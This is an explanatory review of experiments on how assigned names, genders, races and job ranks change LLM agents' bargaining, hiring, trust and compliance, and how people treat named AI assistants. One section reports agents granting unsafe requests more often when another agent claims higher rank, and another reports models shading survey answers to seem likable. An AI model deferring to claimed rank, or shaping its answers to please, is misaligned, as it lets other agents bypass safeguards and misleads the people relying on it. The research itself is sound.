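| Name in the agent's prompt | Supplier sees "Emily" | Supplier sees "Lakisha" |
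|---|---|---|
| Emily | $184 | $188 |
| Lakisha | $186 | $190 |

An ordinary experiment would compare only $184 with $190, the two cases in which the supplier sees the agent's real name. Let $P(a,s)$ be the average price when the agent's prompt contains name $a$ and the supplier sees name $s$, with E for Emily and L for Lakisha. The gap is then

$$P(L,L)-P(E,E)=[P(L,E)-P(E,E)]+[P(L,L)-P(L,E)]$$

The agent pays $2 more as Lakisha even when the supplier believes it is dealing with Emily, so that $2 comes from the agent's own behavior. The other $4 comes from the supplier's response to the name. The two effects can also cancel out. If the agent haggled harder as Lakisha and paid $4 less, an ordinary experiment would find no gap, although the name had affected both parties.

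A simpler design hides the agent's name from the supplier, which sees "Agent 7" in every run. Any remaining gap must start with the agent, but it may still include the supplier's reaction to warmer emails unless the experimenter also fixes the supplier's messages.

Few of the experiments on named agents hide the names from any participant. In the Mafia games, the other players could see whether they were voting on Bob or Diana. In Werewolf and in the ultimatum game with "Mr." and "Ms.", the prompt gave the agent making the decision the other players' names as well as its own.

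### Giving money to someone who cannot refuse

The dictator game also rules out the other party's response as an influence. One player divides a sum of money, and the recipient has to take whatever is left. Unlike a responder in the ultimatum game, the recipient cannot refuse, so the dictator has no strategic reason to give anything. If the description of the recipient stays the same, a change in the split has to come from the dictator.

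Ma (2024) used this game in an early study of personas, giving models demographic attributes and personality traits and varying the temperature. *Benevolent Dictators?* calls Ma's study the closest to its own but notes that Ma did not examine how the system prompt affects the results.

*Benevolent Dictators?* measured how much models' giving in the dictator game changes when only the wording of the instructions changes. It assigned no personas. Eight models received ten neutral versions of the instructions, ten times each. Most models usually gave away half. People give away about 28% on average, according to a 2011 review of human experiments.

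Some changes in wording had surprisingly large effects. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave away far more when the prompt called the currency "BTC" than when it called it "Bitcoin". It also gave away a larger share of larger sums, whereas people give a smaller share. A long system prompt written for DeepSeek's chatbot made Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini more generous, although it contained no instructions on how to divide money. If an experimenter used only one version of the instructions and found that a persona made Gemini more generous, the persona's content might not be the cause.

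Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 split the money evenly in almost every condition, which left little room for a name to change the amount. Finding no effect in such a model would not show that its name is harmless in tasks without an obvious fair answer, such as bargaining over chairs. An agent in the dictator game also gives away money it has no use for, while a purchasing agent has instructions to save its company's money.

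### A recruiter with fairness training

A résumé experiment can also isolate how a role changes the agent making the decision, because applicants cannot respond to a recruiter reading their résumés. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models 2,484 résumés, each in twelve versions that suggested different genders and ethnic groups but had the same work history, education and skills.

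Each model read every version in two roles. The regular recruiter had 4 to 10 years of experience, often relied on "practical intuition under time pressure" and had no formal training in avoiding bias. The senior expert had 10 to 25 years of experience, used standardized methods and had received fairness training. In both roles, the models estimated each applicant's salary three times, with instructions to use the name only, the name and pronouns, or the entire profile. The prompt always included the entire profile.

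Both roles favored men. With the entire-profile instruction, the average estimate was $756 to $2,715 higher for the male version, depending on the model and role. The table shows how much this gap changed, in dollars, when the model switched from the regular recruiter to the senior expert. A negative number means a smaller gap, and an asterisk marks a change significant after correction for multiple tests.

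| Model | Name only | Name and pronouns | Entire profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −177 | −60 | −321* |
| GPT-4o-mini | −250* | −386* | −144 |
| DeepSeek | −900* | −1,004* | −161 |
| Llama | +812* | +992* | +704 |
| Mistral | −490* | −559* | +270 |

Nine of the fifteen changes were significant. Seven narrowed the gap and two, both in Llama, widened it. All nine were small compared with the variation between résumés. The largest was about 0.14 standard deviations. If the changes follow a bell curve, that means the gap narrowed for about 55% of résumés and widened for the rest. With the entire-profile instruction, which is closest to normal use, the role made a significant difference only in GPT-3.5.

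The role had a larger effect on the model's salary estimates for everyone. With the entire profile, the senior expert's estimates were 7.2% higher than the regular recruiter's in Llama and 9.4% lower in Mistral. A developer who checked only the salary gap between men and women would have missed this difference.

The experiment cannot show that fairness training caused any of these changes, because the roles also differ in experience and method. More than two-fifths of the senior Mistral estimates also came from a separate run with a different setup. The gap is only partly a response to names and pronouns, because male versions also contained words such as "decisive" and female versions words such as "empathetic". When Keita and colleagues varied the two kinds of cue separately in four models, the male-coded words raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while a man's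 name, title and pronouns raised it in four of them.

The gap between men and women barely changed between the two personas, even though the regular recruiter's description almost encourages bias and the senior expert's discourages it. That result is still useful to anyone hoping to make an agent fairer by describing it as fair.

### Companions and controlling users

A companion chatbot's persona usually defines its relationship to the user as well as its gender. In *AI Will Always Love You*, Grogan, Kay and Pérez-Ortiz (2025) told five older Meta models, all versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, to adopt the identity of the user's girlfriend, wife, boyfriend, husband or partner. They then presented the models with situations in which the user abuses or controls the companion, such as "I ended a discussion with you and made the decision myself."

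In the test that comes closest to a decision, the model had to say whether the behavior was abusive or controlling. The correct answer was always yes. In some prompts, the user suggested the correct answer, and in others the wrong one. Let $I$ be the difference in the model's accuracy between these two cases, which measures how easily the user can sway it. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the paper's score simplifies to

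$$\frac{I_{\text{persona}}}{I_{\text{no persona}}}-1$$

The user swayed Llama 3 more when it had a persona than when it had none, but swayed Llama 2 less. In the controlling situations, the effect on Llama 3 was largest for the boyfriend and husband personas and smallest for the girlfriend and wife personas.

The scores can also make a modest effect look large. If the user's suggestion changes accuracy by 5 percentage points without a persona and by 15 points with the husband persona, the score is about 2. The suggestion then has three times as much influence with the persona, but the difference is only 10 points.

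Missing answers make the comparison harder to interpret. In the abuse version, Llama 2 13B left almost 90% of the questions unanswered, and adding a persona usually made the models answer fewer. The scores exclude unanswered questions, so scores for different personas may be based on different situations. The researchers also ran each prompt only about three times.

Grogan and colleagues suggest that an AI boyfriend or husband may be more submissive and more prone to abuse. Their experiment does not establish this, because it tested whether the AI agreed with a user's answers to multiple-choice questions, not whether it gave in to the user's demands over a long conversation.

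In another test, the models named the emotion they associated with each situation. In abusive situations, Llama 3 70B chose anger more often when assigned the role of boyfriend or husband, and distress more often in the other roles. But overall, the researchers found no significant evidence that personas made the models choose emotions stereotypically associated with their assigned gender.

### Trust and insistence between agents

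Several agents often work on the same task and can influence each other. In *From Single to Societal*, Li, Liu and Feng (2025) separately measured how an agent with a persona behaves and how another agent responds to it. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 with five gender labels (woman, man, trans woman, trans man and non-binary) and four racial labels (White, Black, Asian and Hispanic).

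The agents worked in pairs on two tasks. In the exam task, they discussed 455 graduate-level science questions, with one agent starting from the correct answer and the other from a wrong one. In the persuasion task, one agent tried to change the other's mind about one of 854 claims, on subjects such as police body cameras. The researchers generated the opening messages in advance, without a persona, and used the same ones with every label.

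In the main tests, only one agent had a persona. Trust is the share of cases in which the agent without a persona switched to the other's position. Because only the label changed, a difference in trust shows how others respond to the label. Insistence is the share of cases in which the agent with the persona kept its own position, which shows how the persona changes that agent's behavior.

The table shows trust, in percent, for four of the labels.

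| Task and model | No persona | Man | Woman | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam, GPT-4o | 82.7 | 85.5 | 86.8 | 80.7 | 82.4 |
| Exam, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.8 | 43.6 | 52.9 | 46.1 | 54.5 |
| Exam, DeepSeek-V3 | 57.2 | 55.2 | 52.6 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Persuasion, GPT-4o | 67.9 | 71.6 | 77.0 | 66.4 | 77.5 |
| Persuasion, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.3 | 40.8 | 44.6 | 34.6 | 47.5 |
| Persuasion, DeepSeek-V3 | 75.4 | 76.7 | 80.4 | 72.5 | 82.1 |

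Agents labeled "White" received less trust than those with any other racial label in all six tests. If the labels made no difference and the tests were independent, the same label would come last in all six in only about one experiment in a thousand. Agents labeled "woman" received more trust than those labeled "man" in every test except the one using DeepSeek's exam answers. These results are unusually consistent for research on personas, though all three models are now old.

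The results for insistence are less consistent. Li and colleagues conclude that agents with male and White personas insist less on their own views. But GPT-4o gave way most readily with the label "Black" in the exam task, and with the labels "Asian" and "woman" in the persuasion task. In the exam task, all three models insisted less as a man than as a woman, but only by 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points.

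The average gap between the highest and lowest label was also smaller for insistence (4.7 points) than for trust (6.7 points). Both figures include some noise, as does any gap between the highest and lowest of several scores. The researchers report that the two most different labels in the persuasion task differed significantly for every model, but picking the most extreme pair after seeing the results makes a significant difference more likely.

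In a later experiment, two agents with personas debated for five rounds. Black agents running on GPT-4o persuaded White ones nearly 10 percentage points more often than the reverse. This comparison swaps both agents' personas, so it combines the effects of trust and insistence. In the earlier tests with GPT-4o, Black personas had an advantage over White ones of 11.1 points in trust and 2.4 points in insistence. If the two effects add up, as Li and colleagues say they appear to, about four-fifths of the advantage comes from how the other agent responds to the persona.

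Agents also tended to agree more often with agents that had the same label. The researchers averaged conformity, the rate at which one agent adopted the other's position, separately for gender and race in each model and task. Conformity was higher between agents with the same label in 11 of these 12 comparisons. The difference averaged about 6 percentage points in the persuasion task and about 1 point in the exam task. It was largest for Gemini, which adopted the other agent's position in 46.0% of persuasion cases when the two had the same racial label and in 33.7% of cases overall.

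Li and colleagues interpret this as in-group favoritism. A simpler possibility is that the model responds to any repeated description. They could test this by giving both agents in some pairs the same irrelevant detail, such as a favorite color. If agents that both liked green also agreed more often, the effect would not be specific to race or gender.

The trust gap can make a group's answers worse. When groups of GPT-4o agents reached agreement, their accuracy was 10% higher if the Black agents had started with the correct answer than if the White agents had. The opening answers were the same in both cases. A company that gives its agents varied identities to encourage different views could therefore get results in which some agents' answers count for more because of their labels.

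These personas were all explicit labels, and each agent could see the other's. The system prompt also told the agents to mirror their persona's knowledge and abilities, as did one of the prompts in Gupta and colleagues' exam tests. Without that instruction, two agents named Emily and Lakisha might influence each other much less.

### Bosses and subordinates

Agents can infer whom to obey from each other's job titles. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, had pairs of agents talk to each other as a principal and a teacher, a manager and an employee, or one of twelve other pairs of unequal rank. Each agent had a short biography suited to its job. The researchers checked the ranks with human judges, who saw a difference in status in 96.5% of the pairs.

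In one experiment, one agent tried to change another's mind on a topic related to their work. In a second, it asked for something a model should refuse, such as "Tell me a dirty joke." The table shows how often the other agent gave in, depending on who asked.

| Model | Persuaded by the lower-ranking agent | Persuaded by the higher-ranking agent | Complied with the lower-ranking agent | Complied with the higher-ranking agent |
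|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 5.2% | 7.4% |

The higher-ranking agent did better in all twelve comparisons, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points for persuasion and 2.0 to 3.7 for unsafe requests. The smaller models generally had larger gaps in persuasion, but GPT-4.1 had the largest gap in unsafe compliance, so choosing a larger model would not reliably solve the problem.

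It is less clear which agent causes the difference, because when the teacher asks instead of the principal, the agent answering also changes from a teacher to a principal. Teachers may defer to principals, or an agent playing a principal may refuse more requests whoever makes them. The higher-ranking agent might also argue better. To separate these explanations, an experimenter could have a teacher agent receive the same request from a principal in some runs and from another teacher in others.

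As the higher-ranking speaker, GPT-4.1 used "I" and similar words less (1.66% of all words, compared with 2.32%) and "we" and similar words more (3.66%, compared with 2.94%), as people in charge tend to do. Qwen and Phi showed no such difference, yet their persuasion gaps were among the largest, so pronoun choice can't explain much of the gap. The higher-ranking agent's arguments could still have been better in other ways.

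Lower-ranking agents might also gain influence by matching the language of the agents they talk to, as lower-status people can. Mario Giulianelli, a computational linguist who did not take part in the study, told Science News (*AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*) that it would be interesting to test whether agents persuade each other this way. Vijjini and colleagues found slightly more matching from lower-ranking agents in most models, but the difference was not significant.

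GPT-5 judged whether each attempt had succeeded. Human annotators agreed with its verdicts in 83% of the persuasion cases and 80% of the unsafe requests they checked. The disagreement rates, 17% and 20%, are several times the size of the gaps in the table. Errors would not create a gap if they were equally common whichever agent asked. But if the conversation reveals which agent is the boss, the judge might be more likely to rule that the subordinate gave in, so the ranks should be hidden from the judge too.

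An agent acting as an accountant arguably should give weight to what the chief financial officer says about the budget. But deference to rank is a security problem if it makes an agent more likely to grant an unsafe request because another agent calls itself a manager.

### Johan and Johanna

People also treat an AI differently depending on how it looks and sounds. In *Identical AI assistants, unequal pay*, Kitson (2026) reports that researchers from the University of Limerick, the University of Zurich and SKEMA Business School had 189 office workers use virtual-reality headsets to brainstorm workplace problems with several AI assistants. One assistant appeared as either Johan, a man in jeans and a T-shirt with a male voice, or Johanna, a woman in a skirt with a female voice. Both ran on the same OpenAI model. After each task, participants received up to four Swiss francs to divide between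 themselves and the assistant.

Participants paid Johan an average of 2.96 francs and Johanna 2.54, and both men and women paid Johanna less. *There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents* (Landymore, 2026) reports that she received 10.25% less, and headlines such as Euronews' *Female AI agents would get paid 10% less than male ones* (2026) repeat the rounded figure. However, the gap of 0.42 francs is 14% of Johan's pay and 10.5% of the four francs available, so the published figure is probably a share of the four francs, calculated from unrounded averages.

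Neither Kitson nor Landymore gives a confidence interval. If half the participants worked with each version and payments had a standard deviation of one franc, the 95% interval for the gap would run from roughly 0.14 to 0.70 francs. Under those assumptions, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be much smaller or larger than the headlines suggest.

This is fairly good evidence that people's responses caused the gap, because the assistants used the same model and participants decided on the payment afterwards. However, the conversations were live, so participants may have spoken to Johanna differently and received different ideas in return. Having everyone rate the same recorded session, with only the voice and appearance changed, would rule this out.

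The experiment also did not isolate the effect of the name, since the voice, face and clothes changed with it. There was only one avatar per gender, and participants rated Johanna as less human-like, although the two avatars had scored similarly in a pilot study. It is therefore unclear whether participants paid her less because she seemed female or because she seemed less human. Participants were also told that the money would fund the AI's development, so it was not exactly a wage.

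According to Kitson, 30 of the 34 participants interviewed said they would trust and pay an assistant the same whatever its gender. A company that asked its staff whether they treat its named agents equally would therefore learn little about how the staff actually behave towards them.

### When people see only a label

Gender seems to matter less when people only read about an AI. In *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (2026), 1,157 people took part in a text-only experiment in which an AI manager decided whether to select them as the best player. The manager's gender (male, female or unspecified) made no significant difference to how people rated its fairness, trustworthiness, competence or leadership. Their ratings depended mostly on whether the manager had selected them.

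That null result is reasonably informative because, with about 386 people per version, the experiment had 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations between any two versions. But people only gave ratings, and they might behave differently when money is at stake.

In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024), 402 people in the United Kingdom played single rounds of the prisoner's dilemma for a bonus, with partners who had gender labels and were described as either people or AI. According to Trinity College Dublin's *Humans bring gender bias to their interactions with AI*, participants were more likely to exploit AI partners labelled female and to distrust those labelled male. They treated human partners with these labels in much the same way.

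Exploitation and distrust can lead to the same move. In the Split or Steal version of the game, a player might steal from a partner they expect to split, to take all five points, or from a partner they expect to steal, to avoid getting nothing. An AI with a female label and one with a male label could therefore end up with equal scores even though people treated them differently. To see the difference, an experimenter has to ask each player what they expect their partner to do.

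A human name may have an effect simply because it makes an agent seem human. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), players bargained in groups of three. In mixed groups, players presented as AI earned an average of £0.725 per round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by those presented as human. The gap appeared whether the prompt described the AI players as autonomous or as acting for people.

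Groups included AI players in the final agreement in 83.5% of rounds and human players in 88.2%, which explains part of the earnings gap. Assuming that players who were left out earned nothing, AI players earned about £0.87 when they were included and human players nearly £1.00, so most of the gap came from worse terms. A purchasing agent that signs its emails "Emily" might therefore get a better price than one that signs them "Agent 7", even if both make the same offers, because the supplier assumes that Emily is a person.

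## Why a persona could change a decision

Suppose the purchasing agent accepts the $190 offer more often as Emily than as Lakisha. The reason determines whether another name, model or purchase would produce the same gap. The model might be imitating a character from its training text, or producing the result the experimenter seems to want. The added words might disturb its output regardless of their meaning. Or the name might change what the model infers about the purchase, such as how much money the company has.

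### Four explanations and their predictions

For imitation to change a decision, the training text has to link the name Emily to a kind of person, and that kind of person to a way of bargaining. The model then has to act on these associations, not just be able to describe them. If this is what happens, the agent's choices should match what the model predicts when an experimenter asks it, in a separate session, how a buyer named Emily would respond.

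The second explanation is that personas act as demand characteristics, a concept from psychology. *Demand Characteristics*, an essay on AI training, defines these as cues that let participants infer a study's purpose and change their behavior to match. Models do respond to such cues. Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want to Be Liked* reports that models recognize a personality survey after a handful of questions and then answer in ways that make them seem likable. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that models give away more money when the prompt mentions an observer. But trying to seem likable can lead a model to act against a study's hypothesis, since a model that tries to look unbiased would ignore its name.

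Experimenters can test for demand effects by telling participants the hypothesis. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* describes doing this with 2,254 people, some of whom played a dictator game. Knowing the hypothesis changed what participants believed about the study, but there was no evidence that it changed their behavior. To run a similar test on an agent, researchers could state in some prompts that they expect Emily to bargain hard, and in others that they expect her to give in.

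The third explanation requires only that every token in a prompt can affect the output. If it is correct, a filler line such as "The door is green" will change decisions about as much as a name does.

The fourth explanation comes from research on simulated shoppers. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o-mini whether a customer would buy each of 40 grocery products at prices from zero to twice the usual level. As the price rose, the simulated customers bought more at first and then less, whereas 991 people who answered similar questions simply bought less.

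To find out why, the researchers had the model fill in details that the prompt left open. When the price was higher, it also filled in a higher price at the last purchase, a more expensive competing product and more days until the product expired. Changing the price had therefore changed other details of the imagined shop. Similarly, the name Mildred might suggest a small family firm and Emily a start-up, and the agent might bargain differently because it assumes a different budget.

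| Explanation | What the experimenter changes | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Asks the model separately how a buyer with that name would decide | The agent's choices match the forecast |
| Pleasing the experimenter | States that the researchers expect one result, or the opposite | The effect follows the stated expectation |
| Disturbance by added text | Replaces the name with filler of the same length | The filler changes decisions about as much |
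| Inference about the task | States the budget, the deadline and the supplier's record | The effect shrinks |

Gui and Toubia recommend a more direct remedy, describing the experimental design to the model, which improved the simulations in every model they tested. For the purchasing agent, the prompt could state that a computer drew the name at random and that it carries no information about the company. However, that would also reveal that the prompt is part of an experiment. If the gap then disappeared, the model might no longer be inferring things about the company from the name, or it might be responding more carefully because the prompt looks like a test. Stating the budget and deadline avoids this problem, although Gui and Toubia warn that a model can give any detail in a prompt more weight than it would have in real life.

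### The assistant as a character

The imitation account goes back at least to 2023, when Shanahan and colleagues described chatbots as playing roles. Marks, Lindsey and Olah develop the idea in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026). In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it written by or about people. According to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a speaker's values and style stay fairly constant, so inferring who is speaking makes the next words easier to predict. Developers then train the model further to make it a helpful assistant. In this account, this post-training selects and refines one of the many characters the model can already simulate.

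Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues (2023) trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German", but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. When a prompt told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. A name alone can therefore change a model's behavior if the training text links the name to that behavior. The link is much weaker for Emily, because the training text contains many different Emilys and few examples of them buying office chairs.

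*Story Imprinting* (2026) adds evidence that models represent human characters and the assistant in overlapping ways. After training on third-person stories about people, models sometimes showed the characters' traits when answering as the assistant.

The account is hard to test. Marks and colleagues attribute mistakes that no person would make, such as ranking 9.11 above 9.9, to a model's limited ability to portray its character. That is plausible for arithmetic, but almost any surprising result could be explained the same way, so predictions have to be made before the experiment. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* also leaves open how complete the account is and whether longer post-training will make future models less like characters.

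A little arithmetic shows why a name might have a much smaller effect than a trait. *R²A* (2026) separates two steps, selecting a persona and acting it out. In a simplified version, with $z$ standing for the possible characters,

$$P(\text{accept}\mid\text{name})=\sum_z P(z\mid\text{name})\,P(\text{accept}\mid z)$$

Suppose an agent can play only two characters, an easygoing buyer who accepts the $190 offer 90% of the time and a tough one who accepts it 50% of the time. If each is equally likely, the agent accepts in 70% of runs. A name that makes the easygoing buyer 55% likely raises acceptance to 72%, while the instruction "you are easygoing" could raise it to nearly 90%. If these characters make the decision in only one run out of ten, and the ordinary assistant makes it in the rest whatever its name, the name raises acceptance by 0.2 percentage points instead of 2.

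Post-training may give the assistant that kind of dominance. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues that post-training removes a pretrained model's flexibility to adopt whatever personality fits the context. This would weaken the effect of names in particular, because a name only hints at a personality.

Yet post-training often strengthens the effect of an attribute that the prompt states outright. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared seven small open models before and after post-training. They varied 57 attributes one at a time, including demographic groups, values and risk tolerance, and measured how much each one changed the model's odds of choosing answer A over answer B. In OLMo-3, the first stage of post-training strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of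 attribute and question type, but weakened the effect of gender for all three question types.

### Whether models take up an assigned name

An assigned name may have no effect on an agent that doesn't adopt it. In an informal test, ten recent models received a single line, "You are Aria, who are you?" Eight accepted the name, though two of them first reasoned in writing about how to handle it. The other two, Grok 4.1 and a version of Claude Opus 4.5 that reasons before answering, rejected it.

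Some models that accepted the name still gave their real developer. GPT-5.2, for example, introduced itself as Aria, created by OpenAI. That is closer to accepting a nickname than to becoming someone else. The refusals are hard to interpret because Aria was also the name of the Opera browser's assistant, so the prompt could look like a request to impersonate another product. The prompt "Your name is Emily" does not have this problem.

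A larger experiment from 2026 tested how strongly models prefer to keep an assigned description of what they are. Researchers gave 13 models descriptions such as a set of trained weights, a single conversation or a lasting character, then asked them to rate the alternatives. Models preferred their assigned description in 75% to 96% of runs, depending on which one it was. When the prompt gave only the model's name and called it an AI assistant, models preferred to switch to a different description 84% of the time.

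A developed identity therefore seems to influence a model more than a one-line introduction does. The newer models also tended to distinguish more sharply between identities they rated highly and ones they rejected, so a name that an older model readily adopted might affect its successor less. But the experiment used no human names, and it measured stated preferences between identities, which may not predict other decisions.

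Experimenters can check whether an agent has adopted its assigned name by asking for its name after it has decided. If an agent called Emily answers that it is Claude, a null result may mean only that it never adopted the name. Experimenters should still analyze all the runs, including those in which the agent didn't adopt the name, because the two groups of runs may differ in other ways.

### Race-coded companions

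If models imitate characters, their portrayals should show which associations they have learned. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotypically Yours*, tested this with companion chatbots, whose users may want them to have a race and a gender. The researchers prompted three models to play 300 personas, each with a stated race, gender, income level and age. Each model completed an aggression questionnaire and a submissiveness questionnaire three times as each persona. The table gives the average aggression scores, on a scale from 29 to 145, and the gaps between models.

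| Stated race | GPT-5-nano | Ministral-14B | Qwen 3.5-9B | Gap among all three | Gap without Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 96.9 | 76.3 | 94.2 | 20.6 | 2.7 |
| Asian | 89.1 | 84.0 | 97.4 | 13.4 | 8.3 |
| Black | 100.5 | 97.1 | 103.2 | 6.1 | 2.7 |
| Hispanic | 99.4 | 97.2 | 103.3 | 6.1 | 3.9 |
| Indigenous | 103.3 | 108.2 | 106.9 | 5.0 | 3.6 |

The models agree much more closely on Black, Hispanic and Indigenous personas than on White ones. Wang and colleagues connect this, on thin evidence, with the argument that AI systems treat whiteness as the default, so that different models portray minority characters similarly but not "unmarked" ones. As they point out, Ministral alone causes the disagreement, and the other two models differ by only 2.7 points on White personas, no more than on Black ones. The prompts also stated "White" as explicitly as any other race, so none of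 these personas was unmarked.

Other patterns were the same in all three models. Asian personas scored as more submissive than White ones, and women as less aggressive and more submissive than men. Personas with lower incomes scored as both more aggressive and more submissive than those with middle incomes. These patterns resemble familiar stereotypes. Models from three developers would be unlikely to share them if the added text only changed the output at random.

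The results are evidence for imitation, but only in self-descriptions, which can differ from behavior. The questionnaires consist of direct questions about the character, including items such as "I can't help getting into arguments when people disagree with me."

### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine what a persona changes inside a model. As the model processes text, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks these activations down into a few active features out of many thousands. Some features correspond to recognizable ideas, such as teaching or reassurance. To test what a feature does, researchers strengthen or weaken it while the model writes and observe how the text changes, a method called steering.

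*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) used this method on Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. It compared the model's features when the model answered as the ordinary assistant, played a persona and wrote a story. The four personas were Jamy, a janitor; Jane, an English teacher; a factory robot; and Poppy, a dog.

The personas kept many of the assistant's characteristic features, so Jane is more like the assistant playing a teacher than like a teacher in a novel. A feature that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of responses from the assistant and from every persona. Even a feature for being Gemma, a language model made by Google, was active in 11% to 68% of responses, depending on the persona. By contrast, most of the assistant's characteristic features were almost absent when the model wrote stories.

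Another feature seems to control how fully the model takes on a role. It was active in 4.3% of the assistant's responses, 45% of Jane's and at least 97.5% of those from the other three personas. Suppressing it made the model sound like an assistant describing or performing the character. This supports a weak form of imitation, in which a persona adds to the assistant without replacing it. Danilov and colleagues confirmed their main findings on a Llama model. However, they studied emotional conversations, not decisions, and the personas differed in far more than their names.

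Feature studies of economic games are more relevant to the question. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B divided money in the dictator game. It gave away 46.4% with no persona, 49.1% as "a generous decision maker" and 22.1% as "a selfish decision maker". The two persona prompts differed by only one word, so prompt length cannot explain the 27-point gap.

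The researchers then looked for features that distinguished the generous prompt from the selfish one. They tested these by activation patching, which copies the values of selected features from one run into another while the prompt stays the same. Copying the values of 328 features associated with multi-step reasoning from the selfish run into the generous one lowered giving by 10.3 points, more than a third of the gap between the two prompts. Copying the same number of other candidate features lowered it by only 0.6 points.

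The effect also carried over to other games. The researchers combined the differences between the two prompts into a single steering direction and applied it to a model with no persona. In a trust game, where an investor decides how much money to give a partner, the model invested 16.4% without steering, 43.2% when steered towards generosity and 2.8% when steered towards selfishness. Steering barely changed its answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it did not simply raise or lower every number. A trait word can evidently change something the model uses in several kinds of social decision. But the model could be using the same features whether it imitates a selfish person or obeys an instruction to be selfish.

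*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that helps separate those two possibilities. The researchers offered Llama-3.3-70B a choice between 50 tokens of game money for certain and a 50% chance of a larger or smaller prize. They compared persona prompts with steering. For some of the steering, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in the model's activations that best separates risky from safe choices.

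| Condition | Prize at which agents began to choose the gamble |
|---|---|
| No persona | About 125 |
| "Barely risky" persona | About 125 |
| "Slightly risky" persona | 20 to 25 |
| Moderate feature steering | About 75 |
| Stronger feature steering | 65 to 70 |

In the "slightly risky" result, the model seems to have treated the word "risky" as an instruction to pick the risky option, whatever the amounts. A taste for risk cannot explain this result, because an agent that gambles for a prize of 20 tokens gives up a certain 50 for a chance to win less, and even a person who loved risk would be better off with the 50. Steering produced more gradual changes, and only at prizes above 50, where a risk-seeking person might reasonably gamble.

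Prompts can also change decisions gradually. In the ultimatum game, Fan and colleagues added worked examples with reasoning to the prompt and varied how many showed the offer being accepted. This gradually raised the lowest offer that agents would accept from about 10 tokens to 40. The same technique had almost no effect in the lottery.

### How well the explanations fit the results

The disturbance caused by added text cannot explain effects as large as those of trait personas in the race to develop AI. It also cannot explain why, in *FinPersona-Bench*, reminders of a persona had a much larger effect than filler and pushed different personas in opposite directions. These changes canceled out when averaged over all three personas (p = 0.89).

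Assigned traits should have strong effects whether the model is imitating a persona or trying to please the experimenter. The lottery result favors a simpler version of the second explanation, in which the model does what the prompt's writer appears to want. The model can do this without recognizing an experiment, so the effect should persist in ordinary work. A purchasing agent told to be "slightly" tough might then reject good offers, much as the lottery agents rejected the guaranteed 50 tokens.

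Demographic personas are harder to explain. The same label often pushes different models' decisions in different directions. In the card game of Cao and colleagues, for example, the "White" persona lowered Qwen3's score and raised DeepSeek's. If the models were imitating the same associations from similar training text, the label should push their decisions in the same direction. Llama's choices in the risk experiments don't fit imitation either. It classified nearly all the women as risk-averse, but chose lotteries almost identically when it played women and men.

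Models are also poor at imitating real groups. On U.S. survey questions, the open models that Zhou and colleagues tested got the direction of differences between groups right only 57% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two halves of the human sample agreed 95% of the time. Models could still be imitating stereotypes, as the companion questionnaires suggest, and each developer's post-training could be suppressing different ones. Wang and colleagues propose something similar for GPT-5-nano, which showed little racial difference in aggression but a large difference by income. This explanation would reconcile the imitation account with the results, but the account would no longer predict which way a label will shift a new model.

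Disturbance from added text would produce effects in inconsistent directions, and the effects do depend heavily on wording. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) found that the way a prompt introduces a demographic persona can significantly change the results in five open models. Disturbance probably explains part of the demographic results, but few of those experiments included prompts with filler text, which are needed to show how much. The content of a persona can matter even in a long prompt, though this also varies. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) used biographical facts to induce historical personas. In Qwen 3 8B, facts about the right person produced the internal change under study, but shuffled biographies and neutral facts of similar length did not. Elsewhere in the study, shuffled biographies produced it too.

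The least tested explanation is that a model may use the persona to infer details the task leaves out. This fits one contrast in the risk experiments. Gender affected Llama's stock investments, where the investor's goals and time horizon were unstated, but not its lottery choices, where there was much less to assume. The contrast is only suggestive, because a model could also answer the lotteries by arithmetic alone. A better test would run the same investment task both as it stands and with the investor's goals, savings and time horizon stated.

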